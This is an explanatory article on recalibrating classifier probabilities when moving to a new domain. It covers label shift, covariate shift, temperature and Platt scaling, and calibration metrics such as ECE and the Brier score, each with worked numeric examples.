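# Recalibrating predicted probabilities for a new domain: methods for label shift and covariate shift, and how they are tested

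## Why calibrated probabilities go wrong in a new domain

Many classifiers return a probability instead of only a decision, such as a 20% chance that a patient will be back in hospital within a month or an 80% chance that a chatbot's answer is correct. People use these probabilities to set thresholds, weigh consequences and decide which cases need a second look. For these uses, events given an 80% probability should happen about 80% of the time; giving likelier events higher probabilities is not enough. A classifier can be well calibrated in this sense on its developers' data but badly calibrated at another hospital, on another website or a year later. Recalibration for a new domain adjusts the probabilities after training, using whatever data is available from the new setting, without changing the classifier itself.

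The *source domain* is the setting that supplied the labelled data for training and initial calibration. The *target domain* is the setting where people now use the classifier, and labels there are scarce or missing. Which recalibration methods can work depends on what the two domains still have in common.

### Calibration relative to a domain

A *probabilistic classifier* is a function f that takes an input x (a patient's record, an image, a text) and returns a probability for each possible label. With two classes, f(x) can be just the probability of the positive class. Many models, including neural networks, first compute a number z, the *logit*, which can take any value, and then convert it to a probability p with the sigmoid function, p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 1.39 gives 0.8 and a logit of −1.39 gives 0.2. The inverse is z = log(p/(1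 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. With more than two classes, there is one logit per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1.

The classifier is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out positive:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, for every p that f reports.

The P on the left refers to a population of inputs and labels, so the claim that a classifier is calibrated is neither true nor false until that population is specified. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, defines calibration with respect to a particular set of cases and notes that a classifier calibrated on one distribution is unlikely to be calibrated on another.

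Calibration also doesn't guarantee that predictions are useful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give two extreme cases that both satisfy the definition. One classifier reports the true probability of the label for every input. The other reports the overall share of positives for every input, which is useless for telling inputs apart. Real classifiers fall somewhere between, and several scores measure their calibration error.

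A classifier can rank cases as well in the target domain as it did in the source domain and still give every one of them the wrong probability. The usual measure of ranking, the AUC, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out that any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged, even though it changes the probabilities.

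### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

A *post-hoc calibrator* is a function, fitted after training, that maps a model's scores to better probabilities. Two come up throughout this subject, mostly because they have few parameters.

*Temperature scaling* divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature. For two classes, the new probability is σ(z/T), where z is the logit and σ is the sigmoid function. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. With T = 2, for example, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.67 and a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.33. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order, so the predicted class doesn't change. Language models use the same operation to make generated text more or less random, but there a person picks T by hand, whereas a calibrator's T comes from labelled data.

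*Platt scaling* fits a slope a and an intercept b on the logit z, and reports σ(az + b). John Platt proposed it for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is an unbounded margin. If a model outputs probabilities instead, they must first be converted to logits, as the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case a = 1/T and b = 0. The intercept in Platt scaling can raise or lower all the probabilities together. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it cannot change a probability of 0.5 or move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other.

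Both calibrators learn their parameters from labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. They minimise the log loss, which is the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that for temperature scaling this loss is convex in 1/T, so almost any optimiser will find the minimum. However, if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration cases, the fit drives T to zero and every probability to 0 or 1. This is a real risk with only a dozen cases, and keeping T at or above 1 prevents it.

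Mattei and Loureiro's derivation also shows that fitting the temperature, a single parameter, imposes only one condition, that the model's average log loss equals the loss expected if its probabilities were true. Platt scaling meets two conditions, one of which is that the average predicted probability equals the share of positives among the calibration cases. All of these conditions concern averages over the source domain, so meeting them there does not ensure that they hold in a new domain.

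Temperature scaling works very well within one domain. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its present name and made it popular as a calibrator. For one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter model to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Guo and colleagues stated that they assume training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

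### Covariate shift and label shift

P is the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y in the source domain, and Q is their joint distribution in the target domain. P can be factored as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y), and Q can be factored in the same two ways. The two standard assumptions about how Q differs from P are covariate shift, where the distribution of x changes but the distribution of y given x stays the same, and label shift, where the distribution of y changes but the distribution of x given y stays the same.

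Under *covariate shift* the inputs change and the probability of each label given the input does not:

P(x) ≠ Q(x), P(y | x) = Q(y | x).

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives an everyday case. A model predicts heart attacks and strokes over the next ten years from a patient's age and whether the patient has diabetes. Its developers used patients from general practice, and a diabetes clinic adopts it. The clinic sees far more people with diabetes, but one may hope that two patients of the same age, both diabetic, run the same risk wherever they are treated.

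Under *label shift* the class frequencies change, while the inputs within each class keep their distribution:

P(y) ≠ Q(y), P(x | y) = Q(x | y).

*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses the standard example of an epidemic. During an outbreak, the disease produces the same symptoms as before, but a person with those symptoms is now more likely to have it.

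The direction of cause and effect can suggest whether to expect label shift or covariate shift. Diseases cause symptoms, so a diagnostic model predicts a cause from its effects, and a change in how common the disease is leaves P(x | y) unchanged (label shift). A prognostic model predicts an effect from its causes, and a change in the mix of patients leaves P(y | x) unchanged (covariate shift). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that both assumptions can hold at once if the input determines the label with certainty. Often neither holds, as under *conditional shift*, where the relation between inputs and labels changes in a way that neither assumption covers. This could easily happen at the diabetes clinic if its patients have more severe diabetes than the model's yes-or-no entry can record.

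### A population whose class frequencies change

Suppose a source domain has 1,000 cases, half of them positive. A classifier gives 500 cases a score of 0.8, and 400 of those are positive. It gives the other 500 a score of 0.2, and 100 of those are positive, so both scores are calibrated. In the target domain, 80% of cases are positive. Under label shift, the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, so 80% of positives and 20% of negatives still score 0.8.

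| Score | Source: positive / negative | Source rate | Target: positive / negative | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 / 100 | 0.80 | 640 / 40 | 0.941 |
| 0.2 | 100 / 400 | 0.20 | 160 / 160 | 0.50 |

A case with score 0.8 is now positive 94.1% of the time, and a case with score 0.2 is positive 50% of the time. The average score in the target domain is about 0.61, but the true share of positives is 0.80. The scores still rank cases as well as before.

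The two errors, 14 and 30 percentage points, are the same size on the logit scale. The odds of being positive have quadrupled at both scores, from 4 to 16 and from 1/4 to 1, so each logit is too low by log 4, or 1.39. Adding this constant to every logit would correct both errors, and Bayes' rule gives the constant once the new class frequencies are known. Temperature scaling could not correct them, because dividing the logit of 0.2 by a finite temperature cannot raise the probability to 0.5.

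A better classifier would have had the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate a task with the same class frequencies, half positive in the source domain and 80% positive in the target, where they can calculate the exact probability of the label for every input. Even a classifier that reports the exact source probabilities is miscalibrated in the target domain. Where it reports 0.5, the true probability is 0.8.

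Medical researchers often see errors of this form and describe them with two numbers. The calibration slope is 1 when the logits have the right spread. *Calibration-in-the-large* is the constant that must be added to every logit to make the average prediction match the observed event rate.

- *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* took a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy to 100 patients in a setting with fewer cases. The AUC was 0.708 in the original data and 0.718 in the new. The slope was 1.13, but the constant was −1.04, enough to turn a predicted 50% into about 26%.
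- *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found a slope of 0.99 and a constant of 0.28 on more recent patients, which it puts down to a probable change in how common the outcome is.
- *Validation of a prediction model for postpartum hospital use in geographic contexts* moved a model from New York City to South Carolina and Florida. It ranked patients about as well as before and overpredicted throughout, and new intercepts were enough to calibrate it.

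These cases do not fit the causal rule of thumb well. All three models are prognostic, so a change in the mix of patients should have affected how well they rank patients but not their calibration, and the reverse happened. The most likely explanation, which van Amsterdam allows for, is that causes missing from the models also differed between the settings. Label shift produces a constant error on the logit scale in an otherwise calibrated model, but so does anything else that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor.

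### A population whose inputs change

Now suppose the inputs fall into two groups that are equally common in the source domain. Group A is positive 90% of the time and group B 50% of the time. The classifier cannot tell the groups apart and gives every case a score of 0.7, which is calibrated in the source domain because 0.7 is the average of 0.9 and 0.5. In the target domain, group B makes up 75% of cases. The positive rate within each group is unchanged, so this is pure covariate shift, but the true rate at score 0.7 is now 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. Weighting the source examples to match the new mix of groups would give the same figure.

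If the classifier had reported 0.9 for group A and 0.5 for group B, the change of mix would not have harmed its calibration. In general, a model that reports the exact probability P(y | x) for every input stays calibrated under covariate shift, as long as the target domain contains no kinds of input that the source domain lacked. Van Amsterdam proves this by showing that an error of zero at every input still averages to zero when the inputs are reweighted. The theorem is stated for a "perfectly calibrated" model, but the proof requires exact probabilities at every input. Ordinary calibration, which only requires predictions to be correct on average at each score, is not enough, since the classifier that gives everybody 0.7 has it in the source domain and loses it when the mix changes.

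Covariate shift harms real models because they give the same score to inputs with different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the resulting error *grouping loss* and found it in pre-trained image and language models, notably under distribution shift. In their example, a cancer score of 0.6 is right on average, but it covers one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. No check of calibration on source data can reveal this, because the errors within the score cancel out until the proportions of the subgroups change.

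Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, show this effect in a simulation where source and target inputs come from different bell-shaped distributions but the probability of the label given the input is the same. They trained a small neural network that learned this relation imperfectly, then calibrated it on source data with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to the scores. Among source cases with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, 70 to 80% were positive, as calibration requires, but nearly all target cases in that range were positive. On the target data, the calibrated model could do worse than the network's raw output.

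### What the new domain supplies

In practice the choice of method starts from the data at hand, and there are three situations.

When there are no target data, one can use the raw probabilities or a calibrator fitted on labelled source data. The second option assumes that a given score still corresponds to the same probability in the new domain, which may be false. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that post-hoc calibrators helped image classifiers on familiar and mildly corrupted pictures, but could make calibration worse under severe shift. Calibrators can be made more robust without knowing the target domain. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on eight image tasks and found that the most robust calibrators were those also fitted on a few images unrelated to the task. Better calibration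 under shift often meant worse calibration in the source domain.

More often there are only *unlabelled target data*, such as when a hospital has its new patients' records but not yet their outcomes. The hospital can see how the inputs and scores have changed, but Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can use such data to determine how often cases with a given score are now positive without an assumption such as label shift or covariate shift. Suppose that every case has a 0.25 probability of being positive in one target domain and a 0.75 probability in another, and that the inputs look the same in both. Whatever probabilities a procedure assigns, they will be off by at least 0.25 on average in at least one of the two domains.

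*A few target labels* remove that obstacle, because they can be used to measure the relation between score and outcome directly, whatever kind of shift has occurred, but the estimates are subject to sampling noise. Afrin and Shihab's experiment covers all three situations with the same language-model graders. It compares calibrators fitted on 24 labelled items from another task, a label-shift correction that uses only the scores of 16 target items, and calibrators fitted on the labels of those same 16 items. If half of all target cases are positive, the share of positives in a random sample of 16 has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 14-point error in the score of 0.8 after the class frequencies changed.

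## How calibrated probabilities are scored

The most common measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort the labelled test cases into bins by predicted probability. In each bin, take the gap between the average prediction and the share of positives. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|

Here n is the number of test cases, nₖ the number in bin k, p̄ₖ their average predicted probability and ȳₖ the share of them that are positive.

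The classifier whose class frequencies changed gives 680 of its 1,000 target cases a score of 0.8, which is 14.1 percentage points too low, and the other 320 a score of 0.2, which is 30 points too low. With one bin per score, the ECE is 0.68 × 0.141 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.192, up from 0 in the source domain. Both scores are too low, so the ECE equals the gap between the average score (0.608) and the share of positives (0.80). Afrin and Shihab prove that the calibration error can never be smaller than this gap, though it can be much larger when errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

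### One classifier, several calibration errors

With more than two classes, "calibrated" can mean several things. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, separate three definitions:

- *Top-label calibration* concerns only the class that the model considers most likely. When the model gives that class a probability of 0.8, it should be right 80% of the time.
- *Classwise calibration* applies the two-class definition to each class in turn, against all the others together.
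- *Canonical calibration* concerns the whole list of probabilities. Among cases that receive (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the three classes should occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. This implies the other two.

The top-label version is the weakest, and it can miss label shift. In the example, a score of 0.2 means an 80% probability of the negative class, so the model's confidence in its predicted class is 0.8 for every case. It classifies 640 positives and 160 negatives correctly, which is 80% of the 1,000 cases. The top-label ECE is therefore 0, although the two scores are off by 14 and 30 percentage points. Kull and colleagues found a milder case in a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. After temperature scaling, the network's top-label error was small enough to pass their test for calibration at the 1% level, but its classwise error was far too large to be due to chance.

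The gaps can also be combined in different ways. The *L1 error* averages their absolute values, as the ECE does. The *L2 error* averages their squares and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. For the same 1,000 target cases, these choices give the following figures:

| Calibration error | Value |
|---|---|
| Top-label, L1 | 0 |
| Positive class, L1 (the ECE above) | 0.192 |
| Positive class, L2 | 0.206 |
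| Positive class, squared gap without the root | 0.042 |
| Both classes, L1, summed | 0.384 |

All of these conventions are in use. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) uses "ℓ2-ECE" for the squared gap without the root. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sums the L1 error over classes. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) averages the L2 error over classes and multiplies it by 100. *h-calibration* (2025) distinguishes the "total" classwise error from the "average", which differ by a factor equal to the number of classes. In a three-class example in *Classifier Calibration*, the average is 0.179 and the sum would be 0.536.

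A reported calibration error may not follow the formula printed in the same paper. Kull and colleagues define their classwise error as an average over classes, but report 0.1857 for the CIFAR-10 network after temperature scaling. An average over ten classes cannot exceed 0.2, because the predictions and the class frequencies each sum to 1, and it approaches 0.2 only if the predictions are almost entirely wrong. The figure is almost certainly on another scale, perhaps the sum. Calibration errors from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the same code produced them on the same test cases.

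### Chance gaps and the choice of bins

A perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE above 0 on a finite test set. If a bin holds 25 cases, each with a true probability of 0.5, the share of positives has a standard error of √(0.25/25) = 0.1. The average absolute deviation of a roughly normal quantity is about 0.8 standard errors, so chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.08. The ECE uses absolute values, so chance gaps in different bins cannot cancel, and the model's ECE will be about 0.08 however many such bins there are. Reducing this to 0.02 takes 400 cases per bin, or 6,000 cases for the usual 15 bins. The noise is smaller when the true rates are close to 0 or 1.

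Afrin and Shihab had only 24 test items for each pair of domains and split them into four bins of six. In bins that small, with rates near 0.5, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.16 between the predicted and observed rates. They therefore used the Brier score and log loss as their main measures and interpreted the ECE only in aggregate.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they could calculate. The bias grew as the true error approached zero, so the ECE is least reliable for well-calibrated models, which recalibration is meant to produce. They needed more than 10,000 cases to detect an error of 2 percentage points, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points.

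The placement of the bins matters too. *Equal-width* bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, while *equal-mass* bins each hold the same number of cases. Image classifiers often give most cases a confidence close to 1, so nearly all cases fall in the top equal-width bin, and the few in each of the other bins give noisy estimates. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave consistently less biased estimates, although equal-width bins were more common.

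Binning can also hide errors. If half the cases in a bin score 0.62 and have a true rate of 0.68, and the other half score 0.68 and have a true rate of 0.62, the bin shows no gap. More bins would reveal the error, but each would hold fewer cases, making its estimate noisier. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, the number of bins that gives the least bias therefore grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number that minimises an upper bound on the bias. In *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019), the bias grew with the number of classes, even for calibrated models.

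A practical safeguard is to compare a model's ECE with the values it could get by chance if it were perfectly calibrated. For the CIFAR-10 network, Kull and colleagues drew new labels at random from the model's own predicted probabilities, which makes the model perfectly calibrated by construction, and recomputed the ECE. They repeated this 10,000 times. The simulated top-label ECE exceeded the real one 170 times, giving a p-value of 0.017.

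Better estimators exist, such as the one in *V-ECE*, which fits a new calibrator on part of the test set and measures how much it improves the predictions on the rest. If the predictions are already calibrated, the new calibrator does not improve them on average. Berta, Braun and colleagues compared estimators on labels drawn from known probabilities. For the two-class L1 error, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the true error in 69 to 98% of trials. The *V-ECE* variants did so in 13 to 34%, and the default version typically recovered 84% of the true error. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default version on accuracy, so it is still usable for two classes.

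No estimator of calibration error is accurate for every distribution. Chatterjee and Barber state that if a model's scores fill an interval around 0.5, any estimator of the squared calibration error will be off by at least 0.125 on average for some distribution, however large the sample. This is because the true rate could jump up and down between neighbouring scores faster than any sample could show. If the true rate varies smoothly with the score, comparing cases with neighbouring scores gives an accurate estimate.

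### The Brier score and log loss

The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. Neither this score nor log loss, which temperature scaling and Platt scaling minimise, requires bins. Both are *proper scores*, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. For example, if the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q.

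The same formula splits the Brier score of a whole classifier into two parts. If C is the true rate of positives among cases with score f, then

E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

This follows from writing f − Y as (f − C) + (C − Y) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because C is the average of Y at each score. The average of (f − C)² is the *calibration error*, here the squared L2 error. The average of (C − Y)² is the *refinement error*, which is low when the scores separate cases that are nearly all positive from cases that are nearly all negative. Every proper score splits this way, although the formulas for the two parts differ.

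Refinement matters because even a useless forecast can easily be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a population has two equally large groups with true rates of 0.9 and 0.3. One forecaster predicts the overall rate, 0.6, for everyone. Another predicts 0.95 for the first group and 0.25 for the second.

| Forecast | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for everybody | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
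| 0.95 and 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.15 | 0.1525 |

The constant forecast has the better ECE but a much worse Brier score. Reporting accuracy alongside the ECE doesn't solve this. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes a trick that keeps every predicted class but replaces every confidence with the same constant. This minimizes the top-label calibration error and leaves accuracy unchanged, so the trick would look like an improvement if only those two numbers were reported. The paper recommends always reporting a proper score.

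The split also makes calibration error easier to interpret. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) expresses it as the percentage of a proper score that recalibration can remove. This is 1.6% for the second forecaster above and 26% for the classifier under label shift, where calibration error accounts for 0.042 of the target Brier score of 0.16.

That classifier's Brier score was also 0.16 in the source domain, where it was perfectly calibrated. Class frequencies are more lopsided in the target domain, which makes its cases easier to predict and exactly offsets the new calibration error. An unchanged Brier score in a new domain is therefore not evidence that the classifier is still calibrated. It is more informative to compare two sets of probabilities on the same target cases. On these cases, a constant forecast of 0.8 would also score 0.16, and the correctly adjusted probabilities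 would score 0.118.

Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. If an event happens after being given a probability of 0, the Brier score for that case is 1 and the log loss is infinite. Afrin and Shihab limited probabilities to between 0.000001 and 0.999999, which caps the log loss for one case at 13.8. In their experiment, temperature scaling fitted on another domain lowered log loss by 3.87 on average. Predicting 0.5 for every case gives a log loss of only 0.69, so most of that improvement must have come from making nearly certain wrong predictions less confident.

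### Ranking and calibration

Strictly increasing calibrators, such as temperature scaling, do not change the AUC (also called AUROC). The AUC depends only on which case in each positive-negative pair scores higher, with ties counting half, and these calibrators preserve both the order of the scores and any ties.

Applying any strictly increasing function to the predicted probabilities leaves the AUC unchanged, even if it makes the probabilities badly calibrated. For example, squaring every probability from a calibrated classifier turns 0.5 into 0.25 but doesn't change the AUC. A classifier can therefore have a high AUC however badly calibrated it is, and a change in AUC cannot show whether recalibration worked. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.147 over the 448 main transfers between domains, while the AUC stayed at 0.611.

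Calibrators that create ties can change the AUC. Isotonic regression gives all scores within a range the same probability, and Platt scaling with a slope of zero gives every case the same probability. Afrin and Shihab did not allow negative slopes, and in 20.3% of their fits on source data the slope fell below 0.01. The average AUC after Platt scaling was 0.588.

### Comparing calibrators by proper scores

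A proper score measures refinement as well as calibration, so the better-calibrated of two classifiers can have the worse score. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena*, a benchmark of post-hoc calibrators, that this doesn't matter when comparing one classifier's probabilities before and after recalibration. A function of the original probabilities cannot separate cases that had the same probability, so it cannot reduce the refinement error, and any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration. If the function merges cases that had different probabilities, the refinement error can rise, and the Brier score includes that increase.

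This reasoning also holds in a new domain, as long as both sets of probabilities are scored on the same labelled target cases. It does not cover methods that use the input as well as the score, since those can improve or worsen refinement.

*CalArena* ranks calibrators by how much they improve the Brier score across nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model, on tabular and image data. The ranking depended on the measure, since calibrators based on binning did well on ECE with 15 bins but often gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration. For two classes, smooth functions with few parameters did best, including Platt scaling on the logits. Fitting the same sigmoid directly to probabilities, as scikit-learn does, made the classical tabular models worse.

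In each of the benchmark's experiments, the calibrator is fitted to a dataset's validation predictions and evaluated on test predictions from the same dataset, so the benchmark does not test domain shift. Its rankings are good evidence about which calibrator to use within a domain, but they don't show which ones would still work well in a new domain.

### Costs at a threshold and the harm rate

People often use a probability to decide whether to act, and then an error matters only if it puts the score on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Suppose that acting on a negative case gives a loss of 0.3 and failing to act on a positive one gives a loss of 0.7. The best rule is to act when the true probability exceeds 0.3. In the label-shift example, cases with a score of 0.2 have a true rate of 0.5, so the expected loss per case is 0.35 if we don't act and 0.15 if we do. Correcting the scores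 reduces the loss by 0.20 per case on 32% of cases. The 14-point error at score 0.8 adds no loss, because 0.8 and the true rate of 0.94 are both above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, correcting the scores would change no decisions.

The Brier score summarises such losses over all thresholds. If acting wrongly incurs a loss of t, failing to act incurs a loss of 1 − t and the threshold is t, then the average loss over all t from 0 to 1 is half the Brier score. A calibrator can lower that average and still raise the loss at the one threshold in use. Afrin and Shihab set a threshold of 0.5 for accepting an answer and a loss of 0.5 for abstaining. Platt scaling, fitted on the other domains together, raised the average loss at that threshold from 0.507 to 0.728. It pushed many scores below the threshold, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%. When the threshold and losses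 are known in advance, the loss at that threshold is worth reporting alongside a proper score.

Averages over many domains can hide failures in some of them. The *harm rate* is the share of source-target pairs in which the recalibrated probabilities score worse than the raw ones. In the 448 transfers, Platt scaling fitted on source data improved the Brier score by 0.052 on average, but made it worse in 34% of pairs. The second figure may matter more to someone recalibrating for a single new hospital or website. But the harm rate counts a trivial loss the same as a disastrous one, and it is noisy when test sets are small. A calibrator that shifted the probabilities slightly, with no real effect, would appear harmful in about half of all pairs by chance, so the harm rate is best read alongside the size of the changes in score.

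## Finding out which kind of shift has occurred

Corrections for label shift and covariate shift can turn the same raw score into very different probabilities, so it matters which assumption is closer to the truth. Unlabelled target data can sometimes rule out one of these assumptions but cannot confirm either.

The earlier classifier gave scores of 0.8 and 0.2 equally often in the source domain, and both were calibrated. If 68% of cases in the target domain score 0.8 and 32% score 0.2, the cause could be label shift to 80% positives, or it could be covariate shift in which the kinds of input that score 0.8 have become more common.

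| What changed | True rate at score 0.8 | True rate at score 0.2 | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only (covariate shift) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Some of both | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Class frequencies only (label shift) | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The distribution of scores is the same in all three rows, but the raw scores need no correction in the first row and a large one in the last. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that several assumptions may fit the same observations and still imply different courses of action.

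### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure can solve this problem without an assumption. Their proof uses the two target domains described earlier, with true rates of 1/4 (target A) and 3/4 (target B). All target cases have the same input, and therefore the same score. A procedure that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data has the same information in both situations, so it must return the same probability q. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in target A and |q − 3/4| in target B. These errors add up to at least 1/2, the distance between the two rates, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

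The best answer is q = 1/2, which is off by 1/4 in both targets. More unlabelled data would not help, because it would only add copies of the same input. The same argument works for rates other than 1/4 and 3/4, and with rates of 0 and 1 it gives a bound of 1/2.

An assumption helps by ruling out one of the two targets. Under covariate shift, for example, the rate at this input must be the same as in the source domain, where it can be estimated from labels. If the source rate is 1/4, target B is impossible. The procedure then does well if the assumption is true, but no one can tell from the unlabelled data if it is false.

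### Equal accuracy gaps with different calibration errors

An alternative that takes less work is to label some target cases and compare their share of positives with the source domain's. In Afrin and Shihab's study a positive is a correct answer, so they call this difference the *accuracy gap*. If the average score equals the share of positives in the source domain, the calibration error in the target domain is at least the accuracy gap minus the change in the average score. For the label-shift example this gives 0.30 − 0.108 = 0.192, which equals the ECE.

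A small accuracy gap, however, does not show that the scores are still calibrated. In Afrin and Shihab's second construction, the score is 1/4 or 3/4, each half the time. The scores are calibrated in the source domain, so half of all cases are positive. Target A is identical to the source. In target B, cases with score 1/4 are positive 3/4 of the time, and cases with score 3/4 are positive 1/4 of the time. Half of all cases are still positive, so the accuracy gap is 0 in both targets, and the distribution of scores is also the same. But the calibration error is 0 in target A and 1/2 in target B.

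Comparing the scores with the labels needed to estimate the gap would have revealed this. In target A, 75% of cases are either positive with the high score or negative with the low one, compared with 25% in target B. In a sample of 16 from target A, such cases will be the majority about 97% of the time. The gap also did poorly on real data. In the experiment with language-model graders, its correlation with the change in Brier score after source-fitted Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

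### Telling source inputs from target inputs

A *domain classifier* is trained on inputs from both domains to predict which domain each one came from. An AUC of 0.5 on held-out inputs means it found no difference between the domains, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them completely. A value clearly above 0.5 shows that the distribution of inputs has changed, but not which kind of shift changed it, because label shift usually changes the inputs as well. The classifier also cannot detect a change in the labels that leaves the distribution of inputs the same, as in both of Afrin and Shihab's constructions.

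Not every detectable difference is worth correcting. *Failing Loudly* (2018), which compared shift detectors on image data, found a statistically significant difference between the training and test parts of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits supposedly split at random, but the difference was too small to worry about. It also found that a domain classifier's predictions helped to characterise a shift and judge how harmful it was.

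The domain classifier's output can also be converted into importance weights for the source examples. The *effective sample size* of these weights is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. With 100 equal weights it is 100. If ten examples have weight 10 and the other 90 have weight 0, it is 10. A low value means that few source examples resemble the target inputs, so a calibrator fitted with these weights will be noisy. The formula involves no labels, so it cannot show whether the covariate-shift assumption holds.

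A high effective sample size can be misleading. In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, the median was 23.9 out of 24, even though the domain classifier had a median AUC of 1.0, which suggests that the source and target texts barely overlapped. The formula depends only on the ratios between weights, so nearly equal weights give a high value even if they are all close to zero. This can happen when no source text resembles the target texts, especially after the largest weights have been clipped. Exact weights average 1 over the source domain when it covers the target domain, so an average far below 1 before any rescaling is a sign of missing overlap.

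The AUC of 1.0 also needs caution, because some of the separation may be overfitting. Each domain classifier had only 40 texts and far more word features than that, and Afrin and Shihab did not use cross-fitting, where a classifier scores only texts it did not train on. Maths problems and coding tasks do use different words, however. Afrin and Shihab also warn that a weighted calibrator's failure does not prove conditional shift, since missing overlap, badly estimated weights or a small sample could equally explain it.

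### Tests on the model's predictions

High-dimensional inputs such as images are difficult to compare directly, so *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) compares the model's predicted classes instead. In the paper's example, a pneumonia detector flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays for several months, then 5% in one week in January.

Under label shift, the share of target cases predicted to be in class i is

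Q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ P(ŷ = i | y = j) · Q(y = j)

where ŷ is the predicted class and y the true one. The first factor is the same in both domains and can be estimated from source data. With two classes, as long as the model flags positives and negatives at different rates, the predicted frequencies change if and only if the true ones do. With more classes, the condition is that the confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true classes, is invertible. An ordinary two-sample test on the predictions then detects a change in class frequencies. On handwritten digits, with half of one digit's examples removed from the source data, this test was more powerful than a leading test on the images themselves, and a better classifier made it more powerful still.

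The test assumes label shift without checking for it. Without that assumption, a change in the predictions shows only that the inputs have changed. The 5% could come from an outbreak, or from a new X-ray machine whose images look like pneumonia to the model. *Failing Loudly* found that tests on predicted probabilities detected many kinds of shift, including some that violate the label-shift assumption. These tests are therefore good at detecting a shift but poor at identifying its kind. According to *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026), a deviation from the source distribution is evidence of new class frequencies if P(x | y) is fixed, and of a new relation P(y | x) if P(x) is fixed.

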